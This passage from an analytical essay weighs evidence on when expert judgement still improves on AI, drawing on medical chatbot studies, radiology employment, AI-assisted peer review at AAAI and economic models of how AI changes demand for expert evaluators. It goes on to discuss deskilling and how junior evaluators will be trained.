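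John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), replied that some of the studies the essay cites were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and that some contradict its conclusions. He gave the example of a February 2026 study in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from chatbots, according to *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. Both sides have something to gain, since Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and Neal Khosla runs a virtual clinic (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026), while the AMA represents doctors.

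The essay's premise fits the usual experimental result, but it does not always hold. In the radiology experiment described earlier, a formula that combined radiologists' judgements with a stronger AI's predictions beat the AI alone.

Whyte's complaint about simulations is fair for the field as a whole. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) concludes from a table of studies that most comparisons of doctors and AI use simulated cases and do not establish safety in real care. Simulations can also put doctors at a disadvantage. Margondai and colleagues discuss a Microsoft system that solved 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists who were not allowed to use search engines or consult colleagues.

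*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply in which Emanuel and Baker-Butler defend the essay. Three of the studies they discuss show how strong each side's evidence is.

One study tested Google's AMIE, an AI that questions patients. Expert physicians rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time for drawing out patients' complaints, compared with 50% for doctors. For asking about medication, the figures were 68% and 45%. This is evidence against the claim that AI can only work with facts a doctor has already collected. But the patients were actors, so Whyte's objection applies. An actor with a script may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient would.

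The second is an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, apparently the same one that Whyte cited. AI did much worse at diagnosis when members of the public described a case to it than when it received a written summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants were describing someone else's illness. One participant read that a patient had the worst headache of their life and told the AI only that it was bad. A real patient might have been more precise. So the AMA's example has the same weakness as AMIE's test, because neither used real patients.

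The third study gives the essay its best support. Zeltzer and colleagues examined 461 real visits in which an AI questioned the patient online and recommended treatment. A doctor then saw the patient and could consult the AI's recommendations. The doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This comes close to comparing AI alone with doctors who use it, but if many doctors didn't read the AI's recommendations, the study mostly compares AI with doctors alone. A doctor also saw every patient, so the study could not show what happens when no doctor is involved.

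It also measured recommendations, not whether patients recovered. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution because of medicine's long experience with improving the quality of care. Researchers traditionally judge that quality by structure, process and outcomes. A better recommendation improves the process, but the outcome may still depend on whether the patient takes the medicine.

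Wachter, himself a doctor, disagrees with less of the essay than the AMA does. He accepts that AI often beats doctors when it has the right facts, and expects it to learn to extract those facts from messy real cases. But he thinks the essay neglects other things doctors do that patients value. He compares doctors to doormen, since a hotel that installs an automatic door may later find that its doorman did more than open it. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone, whereas doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. That number shows how much room there is for improvement, but not how many mistakes an AI would make with the same patients.

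### Uneven improvement and rare cases

On a fixed task, the best weight to give an expert's judgement alongside the AI's falls as the AI's errors shrink, and it can reach zero while the AI still makes mistakes. Models can overtake experts quickly. Margondai and colleagues report that in late 2023, experts with PhDs answered 65% of a set of hard science questions correctly and the best model answered 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year. On other tests, models usually took one or two years to go from well below expert level to above it.

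But an AI that can do a task may not yet do it reliably. Margondai and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task AI can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the tasks it can complete 80% of the time are about a quarter as long. Closing that gap takes two doublings, so at that rate AI would reach 80% reliability on a task about 14 months after reaching 50%. Faster progress would shorten the delay, and a funder that needs 99% reliability would wait longer. In the meantime, an expert who catches failures may be worth a lot even though the AI can often do the whole task.

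Progress is also uneven within what looks like one task. In spring 2026, Metaculus's bots did better than the professionals at forecasting numbers (3.47) but worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice ones (−5.02), though the samples were small. But lists of what AI cannot do go out of date fast. On GAIA, a test of everyday research questions, people scored 92% in 2023 and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, but later AI agents closed much of that gap.

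The last mistakes to disappear may be the most harmful. Suppose a funder receives 950 ordinary proposals and 50 unusual ones, with these invented error rates.

| Proposals | Earlier AI wrong | Later AI wrong | Expert wrong | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary | 10% | 1% | 5% | $5,000 |
| 50 unusual | 40% | 30% | 20% | $200,000 |

The expert does better than the earlier AI on both kinds of proposal. Having the expert decide instead of the AI saves an average of $250 on each ordinary proposal and $40,000 on each unusual one. The total for all 1,000 proposals is about $2.2 million, or $2,200 each. The later AI is wrong on about 2.5% of all proposals, compared with almost 6% for the expert, so the funder should now give the expert only the 50 unusual ones, where each expert decision saves $20,000, for a total of $1 million.

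The expert now has 95% less work, and the total value of that work has fallen by more than half. The expert's decision is worth less than before for both kinds of proposal, but the average value of the decisions the expert still makes is nine times as high, because the AI has taken over all the low-value ones. Someone who looked only at the remaining cases could wrongly conclude that AI had made expertise more valuable.

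A funder might easily miss the expert's remaining advantage because a test on 100 typical proposals would include only about five unusual ones. The AI would get one or two of those wrong, and the expert would get one wrong. Forecasting tournaments have the same problem. If an event happens after the bots gave it 1% and the professionals gave it 5%, the bots lose 161 points to the professionals on that question. That averages 1.6 points per question over 99 questions, which is more than the gap in spring 2026. One such surprise could therefore have doubled the professionals' lead, or reversed it if the bots had given the higher probability.

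### Tools that ask the expert

Better AI could also learn more from experts by asking them questions. If AMIE can draw out a patient's symptoms, a similar tool could interview a researcher who has just visited a district clinic. The Oxford study shows why follow-up questions matter. A patient who mentions only "a bad headache" leaves out the most important symptom. In the same way, a researcher might report "some staffing problems" without explaining that nobody has been paid since March.

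The tool should probably collect the expert's judgement before it shows its own answer. When Tiwari and colleagues gave their language models the existing forecast first, the models' combination value fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. This fits the earlier evidence that clinicians defer more to an AI's suggestion when they see it first.

Interviews like this could keep experts useful as sources of evidence after their own predictions no longer help. But the work would take experts less time, since answering ten questions is quicker than assessing a programme.

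### What each side predicts

The two sides of the medical dispute disagree about what will happen when AI treats real patients without a doctor. Further wins for AI on written cases would not settle this, because Wachter expects them too. If Emanuel and his co-authors are right, patients treated by AI alone should do better than patients whose doctors can overrule the same AI, and the difference should grow with each new model. If Whyte is right that doctors have to stay involved, removing them should lead to worse outcomes, such as missed emergencies. Wachter's view also implies losses that a test of diagnosis would not detect, such as patients who stop coming back.

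A trial could randomly assign patients to an AI alone or to a doctor using the same AI, then count deaths, missed illnesses and patients who dropped out. The trial would need to be large because the two approaches may rarely lead to different outcomes. Adding a doctor could also worsen outcomes in one kind of clinic and improve them in another. That result would fit the essay's forecast of "some, maybe many" workflows better than a claim that one approach is better everywhere.

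In forecasting, Good Judgment argues that superforecasters can hold steady when markets overreact, while an AI tied to market prices will move whenever the market does. In its example, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts about the Federal Reserve when there was news but no signal from the Fed itself, and they turned out to be right. If that argument is right, people should keep beating such systems on questions where markets overreact, even if the two tie on average. If the bots do just as well on those questions, clients will have lost one of the clearest reasons to pay for superforecasters.

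## Demand for experts and the upkeep of their skill

Experts can lose work even while their judgement still improves on the AI's. If AI cuts the expert time per assessment from 10 hours to 3, a funder that commissions 100 assessments a year needs 300 expert hours instead of 1,000. Its demand for expert time rises only if it commissions more than 333 assessments a year.

Better AI affects the demand for experts in three ways. It takes over some of their tasks, so each assessment needs fewer hours of their time. It makes assessments cheaper, so funders commission more of them. Experts still have to do the tasks AI cannot do, and those tasks then limit how many assessments a funder can complete.

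### How far volume has to grow

The growth in volume depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose expert time is the only cost, so that the price of an assessment falls by 70%, and the number commissioned is proportional to price^(−ε). If h is the number of hours per assessment, total expert hours are proportional to:

h × h^(−ε) = h^(1 − ε)

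When h falls, this total rises only if ε is above 1.

| Elasticity | Assessments a year | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 183 | 548 |
| 1 | 333 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 609 | 1,826 |

Other costs make growth in expert hours less likely. If experts charge $100 an hour and each assessment also needs $200 of administration, the price falls only from $1,200 to $500. Expert hours then rise only if ε is above about 1.4.

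An hour of expert time can become more valuable even if the funder buys fewer hours. Suppose an assessment is worth $2,000 to the funder, and AI tools cut the expert time it needs from ten hours to three. Each expert hour then supports $667 of assessments, up from $200. But a funder that does many more assessments will move on to less promising programmes. Once an extra assessment is worth only $600, an extra expert hour supports $200 of assessments again.

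AI also creates more things to assess, because applicants and researchers use it too. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, separates execution, which produces a first version of something, from evaluation, which judges whether it is right. If software can check a share m of the output, and experts have V hours for remaining checks that would take K hours, the share that gets checked is:

m + (1 − m) × V/K

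If 20% of output can be checked without experts (m = 20%) and experts have time to check half of the rest, 60% gets checked. If AI doubles the output and expert time stays the same, the share checked falls to 40%. Experts are then scarcer relative to the work, but there may be no money to hire more of them.

### What three models imply for evaluators

Gans and Goldfarb's model, in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply, also covers how experts use the time that AI frees. Suppose an expert has 12 hours for a review with four tasks, and each hour on a task adds 0.2 to its quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the expert spends three hours on each task, each has a quality of 0.6, and the review has a quality of 0.6⁴, or 0.13. If an AI takes over one task and does it worse than the expert, at a quality of 0.4, the expert can spend four hours on each of the other three, and the review's quality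 rises to 0.4 × 0.8³, or 0.20.

In this model, workers' income can rise as long as AI automates only some of their tasks. Counting the tasks in a job that AI can do will therefore overstate how many people it displaces. Workers are protected only while people still do an important task, and they may lose that task even if they do it better than AI. Demirer and colleagues, whose model lets AI take over whole chains of steps, found that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones. An expert judgement between two automated steps may therefore be more likely to be automated than one at the end of the chain.

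Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, ask what happens when AI does routine work and passes the hard cases up. In their model, knowledge is the share of problems that someone can solve. A worker who gets stuck asks a more knowledgeable "solver", and each request uses a fraction h of the solver's time. If AI agents can solve a share z of problems, one solver can support 1/[h(1 − z)] of them. Computing power is abundant, so competition sets the cost of an agent at what it would produce alone, which is z. An expert who can solve a share s of problems then earns:

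(s − z) / [h(1 − z)]

The table takes h as 0.1 and measures pay in solved problems.

| Problems the AI can solve | Agents per expert | Pay of an expert who can solve 90% | Pay of an expert who can solve 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| 80% | 50 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| 88% | 83 | 1.7 | 9.2 |

Better AI lets each expert oversee more agents, but experts who are good but not the best soon add little to what the agents can do, while the best expert loses almost nothing. If AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people gain the most, because it helps them without competing for their work, although total output is lower than if AI could also do the work itself.

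The model assumes that there are always more problems worth working on, so nobody becomes unemployed. For evaluators, this means an unlimited supply of studies worth assessing. The model also assumes that the expert can solve everything the AI can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops that assumption and allows people and AI to have different kinds of knowledge. Together they can solve problems that neither could solve alone, so an expert with unusual knowledge has value that this table leaves out.

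In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation's effect on pay and employment depends on which tasks it removes. They assume that each worker must be able to do all of a job's remaining tasks. If automation removes the easy tasks, fewer people qualify for what is left, so pay rises and employment falls. If it removes the hard ones, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises. In the United States, computers removed the easy tasks from accounting clerks' jobs and the hard ones from inventory clerks' jobs, with those effects on pay and employment.

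| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Real hourly pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Real hourly pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

The same pattern held across 303 occupations. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson report that when the expertise a job requires rises by one standard deviation, pay rises by about 18%. They acknowledge that the number of accounting jobs could also have fallen because clerks became so productive that employers needed fewer of them. They rule this out in their model by assuming an elasticity of demand above 1, the same threshold as in the volume calculation.

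If AI only extracts data from trials and formats tables, research evaluators should become fewer and better paid. If AI judges the statistics and leaves people to call charities and track down documents, evaluators should become more numerous and less well paid. In the MIT Solve experiment, non-experts with AI screened proposals about as well as experts, which hints at the second outcome.

### Radiologists since 2016

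In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. Prices rose by about a third over the decade, so the real increase was closer to 10%. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a higher average salary of $571,000.

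These figures refute the forecast, but they don't show that AI raised demand. *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that doctors are ordering more scans and radiologists' workloads are growing. Both could have happened without AI. AI may also have saved little time. Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to sort the true alerts from the false ones. If the hours per scan have barely fallen, the figures can't yet show how a larger fall would affect demand for radiologists.

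The law also protects radiologists. Ben_West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, points out that American patients cannot legally choose an AI in place of a radiologist. No such rule stops a private funder from replacing the evaluators who appraise its studies, so they have less protection if AI becomes good enough to do their work.

### More manuscripts than reviewers can handle

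Academic peer review is closer to a funder's work, and its volume is growing fast. Submissions to the journal *Management Science* rose 22%, from 4,710 in 2024 to 5,735 in 2025, according to *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites estimates that language models raise scientists' output of papers by 24% to 89%, depending on the field and the author's background.

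Peer reviewers were already scarce before generative AI, so AI may have worsened the shortage but did not start it. *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, by Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, describes a study of five journals in which reviewers accepted 43.6% of invitations in 2010 and 30.9% in 2017. To get three reviews, an editor had to send about seven invitations in 2010 and ten in 2017. About 10% of reviewers write half of all reviews.

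In most markets, a shortage of workers raises pay and draws in more of them. Journals usually pay reviewers nothing, so a shortage leads to delays or more hurried reviews instead. Gan found that papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, have kept getting about four reviews each since 2021, even as the number of papers grew. Gan also found that reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers less confident, which may mean that less thought goes into each review.

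The AAAI conference received over 30,000 submissions for 2026, up from about 15,000 the year before, and recruited more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as in 2025. It also added an AI review to every paper it fully reviewed. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), the AI system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, running code and searching the literature where useful. It then criticised and revised its own draft. It reviewed all 22,977 of these papers in less than a day, for under $1 each.

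The AI reviews included no scores and replaced no human reviewers, so the conference used more expert time per submission than the year before. The organisers chose this arrangement, and the increase is weak evidence of how much expert time they could have cut.

In the conference's survey, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points above human ones for identifying technical errors, on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues, by 0.38 points, and for containing technical errors, by 0.22. Among committee members, 47% said the AI review raised concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it changed their view of the paper.

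The ratings may overstate the AI's advantage. Participation was voluntary, and everyone knew which review came from the AI. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate all reviews more harshly than other raters do, this alone would lower the human average. The AI's advantage was smaller among committee members.

### How many reviewers a journal needs

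Bhargava and colleagues model a journal that shows every reviewer the same AI review. A reviewer's estimate of a paper's quality has some error, which shrinks as the reviewer spends more time. Each reviewer puts a weight ω on the AI's view and 1 − ω on their own. If the AI's error variance is A, a reviewer's own is B, and there are m reviewers, the variance of their average is:

ω²A + (1 − ω)²B/m

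Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. The first comes from the AI's mistakes, which all the reviewers share.

In one of the paper's examples, three reviewers without AI have a combined variance of 0.476. Two reviewers who split the same total time and give the AI's estimate a weight of 0.2 have a lower variance, 0.463, even though that estimate is less accurate than a single reviewer's. Bhargava and colleagues conclude that a journal can drop a reviewer without losing accuracy.

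By the same formula, the journal would do better to keep all three reviewers. Together they reach 0.385 if they use the AI and each spend as much time as before. If the journal only wants to match its old accuracy, it can save about 36% of reviewer hours by keeping three reviewers and asking each for less time, but only 9% by dropping to two. In this example, AI is a much better substitute for reviewers' time than for independent reviewers.

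The model omits the time reviewers need to read a paper before they can say anything useful. Each extra reviewer repeats that reading, which favours smaller panels. Editors who have to send ten invitations to get three reviews may also prefer to look for only two.

A small saving in reviewer time can greatly shorten waits at a journal near its capacity. In the model, the average response time is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of papers the journal can handle in a year and λ is the number it receives. If *Management Science* could handle 6,000 papers a year, the rise from 4,710 submissions to 5,735 would make authors wait almost five times as long. Saving 9% of reviewer hours would raise capacity to about 6,570 and cut the new waiting time by two-thirds. The journal would still use all the reviewer time it could get, so the AI would shorten the queue without reducing the demand for experts.

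### Losing and gaining skill

Experts who use AI may become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during colonoscopy, and the doctors then used it for some patients but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

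This result is worrying, but the study's design is weak. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI and had no comparison group of centres without it, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. Workload is one possible cause, since the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from earlier ones in ways the researchers did not measure. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts.

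A modest loss of skill could still turn a useful overseer into a harmful one. If an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 decisions, the overseer in the earlier example corrects 15 of its errors and changes about 10 right answers to wrong ones. If lack of practice halves the share of errors the overseer catches, they correct only 7 or 8 but still introduce about 10, so the funder would make fewer mistakes by relying on the AI alone.

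People can also learn from AI. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After AI programs overtook people in 2016, the players made markedly better decisions and tried more new moves. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support workers who received suggested replies from an AI. When the system went down, they still did better than before they had it, which suggests that they had learned from it.

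The Go study is also a comparison over time, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the colonoscopy study. But the different results make sense if a tool's effect on skill depends on how people use it. A Go player can choose a move, compare it with the program's and study the reasons for any difference. A doctor who waits for a box to appear on the screen gets less practice at searching. GiveWell's staff may have been closer to the Go players when an AI pointed out that underweight children tend to gain weight even without treatment. Once they understood that mistake, they could look for it in other programmes.

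A funder can also pay directly to keep its experts in practice. If an assessment takes 3 hours with AI and 10 without, doing one in ten without AI raises the average to 3.7 hours, an increase of 23%. The funder also gets independent judgements to test the AI against.

### Where the next experts will come from

Practice matters even more for people who are not yet experts. Junior researchers learn to judge trials partly by extracting data from hundreds of them, checking the numbers and having someone senior correct their mistakes. If AI does this work, a funder saves money now but may later lack people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

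Gan models the delay by assuming that the senior evaluators who leave each year are replaced by juniors hired a fixed number of years earlier. Suppose an organisation has 100 senior evaluators, loses 3.3% of them a year and hires just enough juniors to replace them. Juniors take ten years to become senior. If the organisation then halves its junior hiring, it still has 100 senior evaluators after ten years, but about 86 after 20 years, about 76 after 30 and eventually 50. Those who remain may also be less skilled if they had less practice as juniors. Gan stresses that this prediction is untested, and because of the delay, nobody could have tested it yet.

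Some evidence suggests that junior hiring has already weakened. Gan cites one study in which employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to others after late 2022. In another, junior employment at firms adopting generative AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, mostly because the adopting firms hired fewer people. Senior employment did not change. But the jobs most exposed to AI are also the easiest to do from home, and a third study found that AI's apparent effect on hiring shrinks sharply after accounting for remote work. In Gan's own data, jobs heavy in execution had been growing more slowly since 2012, and this trend did not change after 2022.

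Hiring the same number of juniors may not be enough to maintain expertise. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models juniors who learn tacit knowledge by working beside an expert. They cannot pay the best experts to teach them, so they offer their labour instead. When machines can do that labour, the best experts take on fewer juniors, and the rest go to weaker mentors. Output rises at once, but good practice spreads more slowly, even if total junior employment stays the same. Good practice spreads faster if AI saves the best experts so much supervision time that they take on more juniors overall.

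The work left for juniors is also harder to learn from. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues that AI takes over the standard tasks juniors used to start with, so they must start on the most difficult ones. An employer that wants to train them has to accept worse work in the meantime, whereas before AI it got cheap, useful labour from juniors while they learned.

One response is to have juniors learn by correcting AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches such a path for call-centre workers, who would start by handling the cases an AI passes to them, then evaluate its quality, and then design its conversations. It is unclear whether firms will pay for this. The reproduction experiment described earlier is also a reason for caution, because teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it. Juniors who only ever see a study alongside the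 AI's verdict may never learn to find such errors themselves. They would probably learn more by assessing each study first, then comparing their answer with the AI's and with the result of any replication attempt.

These measures are worth paying for only if AI will still need expert evaluators to correct it around 2040, when today's juniors will be senior. But a funder that stops training people now cannot quickly reverse that decision, because new experts would take another decade to train. It also cannot count on other organisations to train them, since each one saves money by hiring experts trained elsewhere.
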